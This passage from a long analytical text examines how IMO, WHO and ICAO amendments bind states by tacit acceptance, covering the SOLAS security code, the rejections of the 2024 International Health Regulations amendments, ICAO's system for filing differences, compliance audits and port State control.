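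The IMO's drafting guidance, *MSC.1/Circ.1483*, lists "harmonized and periodic timing" among the principles behind the process. Regular timing helps the industry because owners order ships years before they sail, and yards need to know which rules will apply on delivery. Pending amendments on gas carriers show how complicated this can get. LISCR reports that they would tentatively cover ships contracted from 1 July 2028, ships without a contract whose keels are laid from 1 January 2029, and any ship delivered from 1 July 2032, regardless of when it was ordered. If rules changed every six months, a yard could be building to several versions of SOLAS at once. A fixed date also spares crews, equipment makers and inspectors from constant retraining, and lets national administrations legislate once instead of eight times.

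The cycle is Committee policy, not part of the treaty, so the Committee can depart from it. The guidance allows this after a serious accident or near miss if similar incidents are likely to affect much of the world fleet and existing rules cannot prevent them. It also allows this when changes in other bodies' rules cannot wait. Codes with their own revision schedule, such as the one on dangerous goods, are outside the cycle.

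In practice the exceptions are not that rare. A ban on fire-fighting foams containing PFOS, a toxic chemical, entered into force on 1 January 2026, halfway between two cycle dates, according to *Upcoming IMO requirements entering into force in 2026* (2025), a bulletin from Polski Rejestr Statków, Poland's ship classification society. At the session where it set a 2032 date for the tracking amendment, the Committee also approved the gas-carrier amendments for 1 July 2028. It considered several dates for the tracking rule before settling on the cycle, so governments evidently bargain over the date.

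The Committee also lets governments apply amendments voluntarily before they become binding. In June 2025 it adopted new rules on how pilots board ships. These will not bind anyone until 2028, so the IMO's *Voluntary Early Implementation of the Amendments to SOLAS Regulation V/23* (2025) covers governments applying them sooner. Similarly, the dangerous goods amendments of May 2026 can be applied voluntarily from January 2027 and become binding a year later.

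Ships do not always change when an amendment enters into force. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, a SOLAS change to the structure of ships applies only to ships whose construction begins after it takes effect, so existing ships may sail for decades under the old rule. Equipment rules can also be delayed. For example, the new requirements for testing free-fall lifeboats enter into force in January 2028 but apply only to lifeboats installed from January 2031, almost five years after adoption.

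### The security code after September 2001

Amendments can also take effect in almost the minimum time the procedure allows. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments drew up the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which requires ships and ports to assess threats, prepare security plans and appoint officers responsible for them. A conference of SOLAS parties adopted the code in December 2002, together with changes to several SOLAS chapters. The package entered into force on 1 July 2004, between 18 and 19 months after adoption and less than three years after the attacks. The oldest of the amendments to the 1960 convention had waited about fourteen years.

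Article VIII allows such a conference if one party requests it and a third of the parties agree. A two-thirds vote there has the same effect as one in the Committee, and silence then counts as acceptance unless the conference decides otherwise. The wording seems to let a conference choose a different timetable, perhaps a faster one, but in 2002 the parties followed the ordinary rules.

The code also shows how much tacit acceptance can expand a treaty's scope. States had joined SOLAS for rules about hulls, fires, radios and lifeboats, but by not objecting in 2003 they took on duties on land to guard their ports. MARPOL's rule on new annexes would have required two thirds of the parties to formally accept a comparable step.

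It is harder to judge how much of the speed came from the procedure. Governments wrote the code in about fifteen months because they were frightened, and a procedure can't create that fear. Other amendments moved slowly under the same Article VIII, such as a set from May 1998 that took effect in July 2002. The procedure did keep the urgency from fading during national ratifications. The code also didn't have to wait for new ships to be built, because it concerned plans, staff and equipment more than the structure of ships.

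LISCR reports that a paper submitted to the Committee in May 2026 argued that governments had not substantially revised the code since its adoption, although the threats had changed and transnational organised crime was a growing concern. Many delegations supported a review. For most of the 23 years since the code's adoption, the parties could have brought a revision into force within 18 months of adopting it, but they would first have had to agree on the text.

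## How do the International Health Regulations bind states that stay silent, and why have some refused?

The WHO's Constitution gives the Health Assembly two ways to make binding rules. Under Article 19 it can adopt a convention, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under Article 21 it can adopt regulations, which Article 22 brings into force for every member that doesn't send the Director-General a rejection or reservation within a stated period. After COVID-19 the Assembly used both, amending the International Health Regulations under the opt-out rule in June 2024 and adopting the Pandemic Agreement under Article 19 in May 2025. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, notes that the amendments bound silent states from 19 September 2025, while the agreement cannot take effect until states ratify it.

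Article 21 covers only five subjects: measures against the international spread of disease, names for diseases and causes of death, diagnostic methods, the safety of medicines in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those medicines. The Assembly has used it only for the first two. In 1951 it adopted sanitary regulations on six diseases, and by 1981 only plague, cholera and yellow fever were left. Phelan and Gostin (2025) recount in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* that members called for a revision in 1995 but did not agree on one until 2005, after SARS. The opt-out procedure existed throughout those ten years but could not help until members had agreed on a text to adopt.

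### From proposal to binding rule

Any party to the Regulations or the Director-General can propose an amendment. Article 55 requires the Director-General to send the text to all parties at least four months before the Assembly considers it. Once the Assembly adopts the amendment, the Director-General notifies all states, and the deadlines in Article 59 run from the date of that notice.

Article 65 makes the notice compulsory but sets no date for it. In 2022 it went out three days after adoption, but in 2024 it took 110 days because the WHO first had to align the text in six languages. The table shows how the deadlines worked for the 2024 amendments. A few states had refused an earlier change that shortened the deadlines, so the longer ones still applied to them.

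| Step | Current rule | Date for most states | Date under the older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts the amendments | | 1 June 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
| Director-General notifies states | No deadline | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to reject or make a reservation | 10 months after notice (formerly 18) | 19 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Amendments enter into force | 12 months after notice (formerly 24) | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2026 |

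A state that accepts an amendment but cannot change its own laws in time can declare this under Article 59. It then has up to twelve more months to finish changing them, though the amendment already binds it.

Under Article 61, an amendment does not enter into force for a state that rejects it. Article 63 lets the state withdraw its rejection at any time, and the amendment then binds the state from the day the Director-General receives the notice, or from the general date of entry into force if that is later. The state can make a reservation when it withdraws its rejection.

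As under SOLAS, a state that misses the deadline for refusing a rule cannot refuse it later, and has to persuade the other members to amend the rule again. The Regulations also have no clause that lets a WHO member leave them.

### Reservations and the one-third rule

The Regulations treat a partial rejection as a reservation, which other states can contest. Article 62 forbids reservations incompatible with the object and purpose of the Regulations, and gives the parties three months to object to a reservation to an amendment. The reservation stands if fewer than a third of the 197 parties object, which means fewer than 66.

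If 66 states do object, the Director-General asks the reserving state to withdraw its reservation. If the state declines, it can ask a committee of experts to assess the reservation's practical effect before the Assembly decides the matter by majority vote. A state that loses the vote is in the same position as one that rejected the amendment outright, and is not bound by it until it drops the reservation.

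Responses to earlier reservations suggest that 66 objections would be hard to collect. When the United States accepted the 2005 Regulations, it reserved the right to leave some duties to its state governments. Iran objected, arguing that such a general reservation undermined the Regulations. The European Union's members declared only that they understood the US government to recognise its obligations in full. They responded similarly to a reservation by India, which wanted stricter yellow fever controls.

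Switzerland and the Holy See made reservations to the 2024 amendments. Switzerland accepted everything except a new requirement that states develop the capacity to handle misinformation and disinformation when communicating about health risks, citing freedom of expression and the media. Because the Holy See is a party to the Regulations but not a member of the WHO, it declined to commit itself in advance to decisions of a new financing mechanism under the Assembly, or to let the Assembly settle its disputes with the WHO. Most parties had until 8 November 2025 to object to these reservations, and the states still under the older rule had until 8 February 2026.

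### How the Assembly shortened the deadlines in 2022

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments to fix weaknesses that the pandemic had exposed. That May the Assembly could agree only on changes to the final clauses. The changes cut the time before future amendments enter into force from 24 months to 12, and the time states have to refuse them from 18 months to 10.

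The Assembly made this change through the opt-out procedure, so a government that did not reply by 1 December 2023 has eight months less to refuse each later amendment. SOLAS does not allow its tacit-acceptance rule to be changed by tacit acceptance, but the WHO has no equivalent safeguard.

Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the change. Iran gave no reason. The Netherlands said it could not meet its constitutional requirements before the deadline and promised to withdraw its rejection once it had. New Zealand wanted more time to consider the amendments. Slovakia's new government objected to the shorter deadlines because it feared that some of the much larger set of proposals then under negotiation would conflict with the Slovak constitution.

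The shorter period for refusing amendments took effect on 31 May 2024 for all but the four states that had refused it, one day before the Assembly adopted the larger set of amendments. The United States had started the process and had not refused the shorter period, so it had ten months to decide on the 2024 amendments, while the four refusers had eighteen.

### The eleven rejections

The 2024 amendments began as more than 300 proposals. According to Phelan and Gostin, the negotiations were close to collapse before the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on its final day. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for especially severe and widespread outbreaks of communicable disease. They require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They also set up a committee of all parties to support implementation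 and a mechanism to coordinate funding, and add equity and solidarity as guiding principles.

Eleven states rejected them:

| State | Rejection received in 2025 | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February | Parliament had not yet approved them |
| Israel | 4 July | "Current circumstances" |
| Canada | 8 July | Its treaty process was unfinished |
| Czech Republic | 14 July | It could not meet constitutional requirements in time |
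| Germany | 14 July | The legislation was still in progress |
| Philippines | 15 July | It had not yet met domestic legal requirements |
| Austria | 17 July | Parliament had not yet approved them |
| United States | 17 July | None in its note, but a public statement objected to WHO power over national measures |
| Argentina | 18 July | A review of legal, institutional and budgetary implications |
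| Italy | 18 July | None |
| Brazil | 19 July | Congress had not yet approved them |

Seven of the eleven (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) were waiting for approval at home. Several expressed support for the amendments even as they rejected them. Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" the step, and the Philippines welcomed the amendments. Austria called its rejection preliminary and promised that it "will be withdrawn once the Parliament of Austria has approved" the amendments. The governments' own notes don't support South Centre's view that the rejections other than the American one were mainly due to concern for national sovereignty.

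Brazil supported the amendments but told the WHO that the Assembly's resolution gave them only the status of a recommendation. It then rejected them in case they were binding. Panama had made a similar argument about ICAO's annexes in 1944.

Eight more states accepted the amendments but asked for extra time to adapt their laws: Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa. Like Germany, they needed new legislation. But Germany's constitution requires parliament to approve such an obligation before it binds the country, while the constitutions of these eight states let them take on the obligation first and use the extra twelve months to change their laws.

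According to the EU text on acceptance, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, the Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus and they would bind every WHO member that did not refuse. To get EU countries to act together, the EU's Council of ministers invited them on 26 May 2025 to accept the amendments. That was less than eight weeks before the deadline, and Hungary complained that the decision had come too late for its own legislative procedure. Five EU countries still rejected the amendments.

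### Rejections withdrawn

Germany rejected the amendments temporarily while it prepared the legislation needed to apply them. The WHO received the rejection on 14 July 2025, five days before the deadline, and the German cabinet approved the bill on 16 July. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Gesundheit (14. Ausschuss)* (2025), a committee report of 5 November, explains that the amendments had by then entered into force internationally, but that the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, required an act of parliament before they could apply in Germany. The Bundestag then passed the act, which also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*.

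Germany no longer appears among the refusing states in a presentation by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes in *Update from the World Health Organization*. The presentation must date from December 2025 or later, because it counts Palestine, which joined the Regulations that month. Canada has since withdrawn its rejection too. The other nine rejections were still on the WHO's list.

It is harder to predict whether Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States will withdraw their rejections. None of the four promised to do so, although Israel expressly reserved the right.

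### What happens when a state leaves the WHO

In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave the WHO on 22 January 2026. The WHO Constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved a right to leave on a year's notice. The WHO describes the notice as still pending before its governing bodies.

Leaving the WHO does not by itself end a state's obligations under the Regulations. Phelan and Gostin treat membership and being a party to the Regulations as separate questions, and the US government took the same view in July 2025. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US health department (HHS) warned that the amendments would become binding unless the country rejected them by 19 July, regardless of its withdrawal from the organisation, so the government had to use the opt-out procedure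 even though it believed it was already leaving.

The older text, including the 2022 change to the deadlines, therefore still applies to the United States. Under Article 64, states outside the WHO can be parties to the Regulations and can leave them on six months' notice. The article's wording, a state "not a Member of WHO which has become a party", probably also covers former members, though it seems to have been written for states that joined as outsiders. If former members are covered, leaving the WHO would give the United States a way out of the Regulations that members do not have.

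Until it used that exit, a former member could still refuse amendments but could no longer vote on them, because only members vote in the Assembly. ICAO members without a Council seat are in a similar position.

### Several versions in force at once

Shideed and Barragán Montes count three versions of the Regulations. The version with all the amendments was in force for 184 of the 197 parties, and Canada's withdrawal of its rejection brings that to 185. The other parties were:

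| Version in force | Parties, after Canada's withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Amendments of 2014 and 2022 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| Amendment of 2014 only | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

Switzerland and the Holy See are on neither list, so the WHO evidently treats the newest text as applying to them, subject to their reservations.

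A fourth version is possible. The Netherlands rejected both sets of amendments, but Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had until 19 March 2026 to decide on the 2024 set. Pfeil, a witness at the Bundestag's hearing on the German bill, gave these later dates for the four states. If any of the three stayed silent, the 2024 amendments took effect for it on 19 September 2026 without the 2022 ones. Like most states, it would have to name a national authority, but it would still have eighteen months to refuse the next amendment.

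Having different versions of the Regulations in force matters less than it may seem. At least nine states (the eight in the first row of the table and the Netherlands) have not accepted the new "pandemic emergency" alert. But the new text defines it as a kind of "public health emergency of international concern", the older alert that every party has accepted, so these states' existing duties should still apply if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency. The WHO's recommendations are advice under either alert.

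It is unclear whether a state that rejected the amendments can sit on the new committee. The committee's members are "all States Parties", but such a state has not accepted the article that creates the committee. The committee was due to meet for the first time by September 2026. It adopts its own terms of reference and those of the funding mechanism by consensus, so a rejecting state with a seat could delay either.

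The parties also no longer share the same deadlines. When Switzerland made its reservation, how long each party had to object depended on which version of the Regulations applied to it. The WHO has to keep a table showing which text is in force for each state and since when. This tends to happen when states can opt out of changes to the amendment procedure itself, and the next amendment will again have two sets of dates unless the four states that refused withdraw their refusals.

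### Does consent by silence bypass parliaments?

Critics of the amendments have conflated two objections, one about sovereignty and one about democracy. The US Department of Health and Human Services raised the sovereignty objection, arguing that the amended Regulations would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit".

The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms that, under the amendments, the Director-General can still only recommend measures after declaring an emergency, and states decide whether to follow them. The new committee cannot punish anyone. *International Health Regulations amendments* (Dalton 2025), a statement by Britain's public health minister, goes further and claims that no proposal during the negotiations would have let the WHO impose lockdowns, vaccination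 or border restrictions on Britain. Slovakia's government, however, thought some of the early proposals would override its constitution. The Assembly dropped most of the 300 proposals, and some of the alarm in 2025 was probably a response to those early versions.

The British review also found that the country already complied with all but three of the new obligations. It still had to name its health security agency as the national authority, include the new alert level in its pandemic plans, and send representatives to the committee. The amendments require more of poorer countries, which have further to go in building laboratories and surveillance.

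Any state could also refuse without legal penalty and without giving a reason. A state that can reject a rule with one letter has lost little sovereignty. But this defence holds only for ten months, after which a new government cannot reject a rule its predecessor accepted.

The democratic objection is stronger, because it concerns who in a state decides. A treaty that needs ratification does not bind a state whose parliament does nothing, but an amendment under the opt-out rule does, unless the government rejects it. Only the government can do so, which means a parliament that opposes an amendment depends on ministers who may favour it.

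Britain and Germany responded differently to the same amendments because national law gave their parliaments different roles. British officials reviewed the amendments across government and consulted the devolved administrations. Dalton then informed Parliament on 14 July 2025, five days before the deadline, that the government had accepted them all. Members of Parliament could question the decision but had no vote on it. The German government supported the amendments but rejected them because the constitution gave the decision to parliament. A bill on the amendments then went through a committee, a hearing with outside experts and votes in the Bundestag.

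The opt-out rule gives the executive control over refusing as well as accepting. The United States sent its rejection as a diplomatic note, and two cabinet secretaries announced it. A legislature that wanted its country to accept would have been no better placed than one that wanted it to refuse.

Supporters of the procedure can reply that the Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus and that every member was entitled to attend. This is a good answer to a government that complains the rule was imposed on it, since its own delegation could have objected. It is a weaker answer to a parliament, because delegations in Geneva represent governments. Consensus on the last day of a difficult Assembly also means only that no delegation chose to block the text, and eleven of the states that joined it later rejected the amendments.

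Another defence is that states agreed to the procedure when they joined the WHO, often with parliamentary approval, and that Article 21 limits it to five subjects. The strength of this defence depends on how broadly the Assembly reads that list. Phelan and Gostin argue that the 2024 amendments, which cover financing and access to medicines, confirm a broad reading of the Assembly's power, and they welcome it as a way to make international law more responsive. But a broad reading also helps the critics, because a parliament that approved rules on quarantine in 1948 did not obviously approve a mechanism for coordinating health funding. The security code raised a similar problem at the IMO, where tacit acceptance extended a treaty about ships to port security.

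Negotiators put the most contested subjects in the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that needs ratification. These include sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits from their use, spreading production across more countries, and transferring technology. Parliaments will therefore decide on most of the commitments likely to cost money, although the state of the negotiations may explain this as much as principle does.

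Legal scholars have long debated how much international law still depends on consent. Laurence Helfer wrote about "nonconsensual" lawmaking in 2008, and in 2014 Nico Krisch asked whether the need for global public goods was causing a "decay of consent". The Regulations don't fit either phrase neatly, because states keep a full right to refuse, and eleven used it in 2025. The procedure does weaken the link between a state's consent and a decision by its legislature. Seven governments restored that link by rejecting the amendments until their parliaments had voted, so for them the opt-out procedure worked like the explicit acceptance it was meant to replace.

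### Did the shorter deadline cause more rejections?

The number of rejections rose after the Assembly cut the time to refuse:

| Change to the Regulations | Time to refuse | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rewrite, 2005 | 18 months | 0 |
| Yellow fever certificates valid for life, 2014 | 18 months | 0 |
| Shorter deadlines, 2022 | 18 months | 4 |
| Pandemic emergencies and other changes, 2024 | 10 months | 11 |

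The 2005 revision replaced a list of three diseases with duties covering every kind of health threat, and required far greater changes to national law than the 2024 amendments did. Yet no state rejected it, and only Tonga declared that it needed more time to adapt its laws. In 2025, eight states asked for more time on the 2024 amendments, and seven rejected them while waiting for approval.

By then the pandemic had turned the WHO into a subject of party politics, and a longer deadline would probably not have changed the decisions of Argentina, Israel, Italy or the United States. The four rejections in 2022 came under the old eighteen-month period, so the shorter period can't explain them.

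The Netherlands is a useful check because it had eighteen months on both occasions. It missed the first deadline, and in February 2025, thirteen months before the second, it told the WHO that it would miss that one too. Even the old eighteen-month period was too short for Dutch parliamentary procedure.

Germany, by contrast, could probably have finished in time under the old rule and never sent a rejection. Its government would have had until March 2026 to refuse, and its bill was before the Bundestag's health committee by November 2025. Germany and Canada also both held early elections during the ten months, which cost them legislative time that a longer deadline might have made up for. Eighteen months might not have been enough for Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic and the Philippines, which were still on the WHO's list at least fifteen months after the notice.

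The shorter deadline therefore probably caused some of the seven procedural rejections, and almost certainly none of the other four. It also brought the amendments into force a year earlier for more than 180 states. Whether that was worth any extra rejections depends on how quickly the remaining governments withdraw their rejections, and on whether a pandemic starts before they do.

The word "rejection" may itself have done some harm. Under MARPOL, a party can give notice that an amendment needs its express approval. The WHO has no equivalent, so a government that supports an amendment but must wait for its parliament has to file a rejection, just as an opponent would. Seven supporters of the 2024 amendments were therefore listed alongside the United States, which made the opposition look almost three times as large as it was.

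## How often do states opt out, and do the rest comply?

States seldom opt out of a whole rule. By the WHO's latest count, nine of the 197 parties to the International Health Regulations still refused the 2024 amendments, and formal objections at the IMO seem to be even rarer. Almost every ICAO member has filed differences, but a difference can be as small as an extra phrase in a national regulation. These counts leave out governments that stay silent and then fail to apply the rule, which appears to be a much more common problem at all three agencies.

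### How many states file differences

As of 2024, 188 states, or 97 percent of the membership, had notified ICAO of differences through its electronic filing system, according to slides that ICAO (2025) prepared for a workshop in Malaysia. To file, a state compares its regulations with an annex, marks whether it complies with each provision, and describes any difference. ICAO also asks states to report compliance, which Article 38 does not require. If every state did so for every amendment, nobody would have to guess whether a state that filed nothing was complying.

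The total is weaker evidence of regular filing than it looks. ICAO does not break it down by annex or date, so a state that last filed in 2012 may count the same as one that files every year. According to ICAO's *Electronic Filling of Differences (EFOD) System*, a set of training slides, ICAO also copied data from 153 states into the system in January 2011, using checklists the states had completed for its safety audits. It asked them to verify the entries that April. A state could therefore appear in the system without routinely checking new amendments against its own law.

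ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) reports that audits found more than 70 percent of states had no effective system for identifying differences from ICAO standards and notifying ICAO of them. The audits seem to predate ICAO's 2013 study of the problem, so the share may have fallen since.

The number of differences a state files is also a poor measure of disagreement. *Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices And Procedures*, from Portugal's air navigation service, NAV Portugal, lists a difference from an Annex 2 rule on when a flight needs a flight plan. The ICAO rule requires one for any flight across international borders, and the EU version adds "unless otherwise prescribed by the States concerned". The wording comes from an EU regulation, so the other 26 member states presumably have the same difference. One phrase could therefore add 27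 entries to ICAO's records.

States that check carefully will tend to file more notices of difference. EU countries have lawyers who compare texts line by line, and the European Commission also proposes notices about existing Standards when a change in EU law creates a new difference. A country that has filed many notices may therefore comply better than one that has filed none.

### Why many states do not file

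In its 2013 study, ICAO mostly blamed weak administration for states' failure to report differences. Besides the lack of procedures, it found that 52 percent of audited states had no formal training programmes for the staff involved. ICAO's own guidance was inconsistent about what counted as a difference. Some governments gave aviation a lower priority than health, education or reducing poverty, and their aviation authorities may have considered filing less important than licensing and inspection. ICAO's delays in publishing differences may also have discouraged states from reporting them, because a notice has little effect if nobody can read it for two years.

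Venezuela's *Development of Guidance Material for the Identification and Notification of Differences* (2013) argued that the instructions ICAO sent with each amendment did not explain in practical terms how to report differences. ICAO had introduced electronic filing to replace paper, but its letters still told states to use an attached form. Venezuela also wanted states to be able to download a dated copy of each filing, because not everyone who needed the information had access to the system.

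ICAO writes to each state's civil aviation authority, but the Standards in Annex 9, which covers the handling of passengers and cargo at borders, concern immigration, customs, health and police authorities. ICAO lists delays in passing documents on and difficulty in finding the responsible office among the reasons states don't comply with this annex. Some of the annex's Standards also depend on bodies outside government.

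In other cases the Standard may be harder to apply than its drafters expected. A paper to ICAO's 41st Assembly in 2022 suggested that inaccurate assessments of a Standard's impact and complexity might explain why states and industry had recently struggled to apply new Standards on time.

Almost all of these reasons concern capacity rather than opposition to the rules. That is plausible, since most amendments are technical and uncontroversial, but it may also be partly a matter of tact. A government has an incentive to blame a staff shortage when the real reason is cost or reluctance, and an organisation run by its members is unlikely to accuse them of ignoring a rule on purpose.

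ICAO was slow to fix the parts it controlled. It consulted states twice on a revised guidance note, in 2014 and 2015, and the Council approved the revision in February 2016. The full manual appeared in January 2019, five and a half years after the study, about twice as long as a typical Standard takes to go from proposal to application. Practical difficulties persist even in Europe. The European Civil Aviation Conference's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) describes a July 2025 workshop on filing differences from Annex 9, attended by officials from 15 countries.

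### How many states answer ICAO's letters

Better numbers exist for an earlier stage, when ICAO sends draft amendments to its members for comment. ICAO (2016) examined the replies to 61 letters that it sent between 2011 and 2015 to all of its member states, which then numbered 191. The average state answered 17 letters, or 28 percent. China and Greece answered the most, with 59 each. Of the 121 states that answered 17 or fewer, 30 answered none.

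An average ICAO letter drew replies from about 53 governments. Blocking a Standard after adoption would have required 96 states to register disapproval, so even if all the governments that usually replied had opposed an amendment, they would have needed more than 40 others to join them. ICAO has never had a Standard blocked, partly because many states do not answer its letters.

The figures cover comments on drafts, so they don't show how many states file differences or comply. A government that doesn't reply to a draft may simply have no objection. ICAO's policy is that states should at least say whether they agree, but ICAO found that some were hardly aware that they should reply when they had no comment. It also suspected that it was sending too many letters, sometimes to outdated addresses, with long attachments that small administrations could not process. Headquarters alone sent 70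 to 100 circular letters a year on all subjects.

The Assembly had already urged states to reply so that the Council would not base decisions on a few responses. In its 2018 annual report, ICAO still put the response rate at around 30 percent. It planned to send fewer letters, amend its Standards less often and give states more time to answer.

### Objections and blocked amendments at the IMO

The IMO publishes a running list of the parties, reservations and objections to amendments for its treaties. Objections such as Britain's to the SOLAS amendments of April 1992 seem to be uncommon, and no amendment to SOLAS or MARPOL appears ever to have drawn enough objections to be blocked.

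No SOLAS amendment has yet failed through objections after adoption, partly because committees avoid adopting amendments that major registries are ready to block. The ship-tracking amendment could be the first if the Maritime Safety Committee adopts it in December 2026 and enough large registries object.

A count of objections also misses milder ways of staying out, such as a temporary exemption under SOLAS or a notice under MARPOL that an amendment needs a state's express approval. And it cannot show whether the majority of states, which did not object, put an amendment into national law, trained their inspectors or checked their ships. The IMO relies on audits to find that out.

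### What the safety audits measure

ICAO's auditors ask each state several hundred questions about how it supervises aviation, such as whether it has adequate laws, qualified inspectors and a system for correcting faults. The state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The global average has been a little under 70 percent in recent years. A few states score above 95 percent and some below 30.

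States did unusually badly at notifying differences compared with that average, as fewer than 30 percent had an effective system for it. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, but it suggests that many governments that supervise airlines reasonably well still could not say exactly where their rules differed from ICAO's.

The score measures a government's ability to supervise, not how often airlines or airports break the rules. A state could score well and still have an unreported difference, or score badly while its main airline followed every Standard because its insurers and foreign partners insisted. Scores can also be out of date, because ICAO does not audit every state every year.

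The IMO's audits have been compulsory since 2016 and follow a cycle of about seven years. Auditors check whether a government carries out its duties as a flag state, a port state and a coastal state. They record shortcomings for the government to correct but give no overall score, and the IMO's summaries omit country names. Readers therefore cannot rank states or compare those that objected to an amendment with those that accepted it.

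The IMO's audits have repeatedly found that governments often fail to put amendments into national law by the time they enter into force. Britain's ambulatory references are meant to close this gap.

### Compliance with the Health Regulations

No state rejected the 2005 Regulations, but many did not fully comply by the original deadline. Each party had to develop core capacities, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff, by June 2012, but could ask for extensions. By November 2014, only 64 states, about a third of the parties, had told the WHO that they had met the requirement. Another 81 had asked for a further extension, and 48 had not told the WHO where they stood.

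States now score their own capacities every year on a scale of 0 to 100, and the global average has been around 65. Because these are self-assessments, a ministry can inflate its score, or understate it to attract aid. Outside experts have evaluated more than a hundred countries, but only at each government's invitation, and they often give lower scores than the governments gave themselves. The scores also did not predict performance very well. The United States and Britain both rated their capacities highly before COVID-19, then had higher death rates than many countries with lower scores.

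The pandemic also showed how states behave when an emergency makes a rule inconvenient. On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared an international emergency and advised against restricting travel or trade. By the end of April, according to the UN's tourism agency, every destination in the world had introduced travel restrictions.

A country that departs from the WHO's recommendations does not necessarily break the Regulations, because the recommendations are only advice. Article 43 allows a state to take stricter measures if they rest on scientific evidence and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. Some legal scholars argued early in 2020 that bans on travellers from China failed this test. Others replied that governments facing a new virus could reasonably doubt the WHO's advice. The Regulations had no compliance body to examine such measures, so the dispute had little practical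 effect.

The duty to report is easier to judge. A state that refuses entry to travellers for more than 24 hours must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours of introducing the measure. In early February 2020, by the WHO's tally, about two thirds of the countries known to have restricted travel had not given their reasons. By 27 February, 38 countries had reported. Reporting takes almost no effort and does not limit what a state may do, so the burden cannot explain the failure. Officials under pressure probably did not see the report as urgent.

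Negotiators of the 2024 amendments rejected most proposals to tighten Article 43. They only gave the Director-General a role in helping states consult each other about such measures.

### Does the default explain why states stay in?

All three procedures rest on the assumption that more states will be bound if they must opt out than if they must opt in. *Treaty Options* (Galbraith, 2013) tests this assumption by studying optional clauses in treaties, and concludes that the way a treaty frames a choice "matters powerfully". It also concludes that the pattern fits behavioural economics better than rational choice, which would predict little difference because sending a letter takes little effort either way.

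Some of her evidence concerns clauses that let the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, decide disputes about a treaty. Only a small percentage of states accept the court's jurisdiction when they have to opt in, according to a summary in Climate Home News' *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*. Similarly, research has found that people are much more likely to stay in a pension scheme that enrols them automatically than to join one themselves.

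The type of treaty could produce the same pattern without any effect from the default. Negotiators may choose an opt-in clause because they expect resistance, and an opt-out clause when they expect most states to agree. States that strongly dislike the court may also stay away from a treaty that would bind them to it by default, which leaves a more willing group of parties. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where the subject and the states stay roughly the same while the default changes:

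| Comparison | When states must opt in | When states must opt out | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN torture convention | About 70 of some 175 parties accept complaints from individuals | More than 150 are open to inquiries into systematic torture | Complaints and inquiries expose a government to different risks |
| MARPOL | 108 of 162 parties have joined the air pollution annex | Amendments to the oil and chemicals annexes bind all 162, apart from any that decline | Air pollution was a new subject |
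| SOLAS | None of the seven amendments to the 1960 convention entered into force | Amendments to the 1974 convention entered into force every year from 2006 to 2017 | The period and the content of the amendments |

The SOLAS case is the most convincing, because states' attitude to ship safety did not change suddenly in 1974. In the other two rows, the subject matter could explain much of the gap.

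Even where the default matters, governments may leave it alone for rational rather than psychological reasons. In many countries, opting in requires a vote in parliament, while accepting by silence requires no action. Refusing can also be more embarrassing than never joining. Germany's temporary rejection of health amendments that its government supported also suggests that psychology may not explain the default's effect.

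Galbraith studied choices that accompany a treaty, which foreign ministry lawyers usually consider when their country joins. An ICAO amendment is one of dozens of letters sent to an aviation authority. States are probably more likely to accept the default there out of inertia, but consent given this way is weaker. The IMO could help to show whether states bound by default comply less than states that chose to be bound by publishing its audit findings by country. Many governments are bound both by amendments they never answered and by protocols they ratified, so their compliance with the two could be compared.

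## Why do states follow rules they are free to refuse?

States follow some rules because other countries make it expensive to ignore them. Ships and airlines earn money by entering foreign territory, and the country that controls the port or airport can turn them away. That pressure explains why shipowners pay for equipment that a new rule requires, and why Mexico announced in October 2026 that it would hire 100 more people to supervise aviation. Inertia can't explain either decision, though it may explain why a ministry leaves a letter from ICAO unanswered.

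### Port State control

Under port State control, countries inspect foreign ships that enter their ports. The flag state is mainly responsible for keeping its ships up to standard, and the IMO's *Port State Control* describes these inspections as a "second line of defence". An inspector checks the ship's certificates, looks more closely if something seems wrong, and records each fault for the owner to correct. If the faults make the ship a danger to its crew or the sea, the port detains it until the owner repairs them. The owner pays for the repairs and loses income while the ship is detained.

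Nine regional groups coordinate port inspections, so a ship can't easily avoid a strict port by using a lax one nearby. Fourteen European countries founded the oldest group, the Paris MoU, in 1982, and it now has 27 members. The Paris MoU (2026) reports that its members detained ships in 4.18 percent of inspections in 2025, up from 4.03 percent in 2024, and banned 19 ships from their ports. The 2025 rate reflects 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections, according to *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, a bulletin from IIMS, a marine surveyors' institute.

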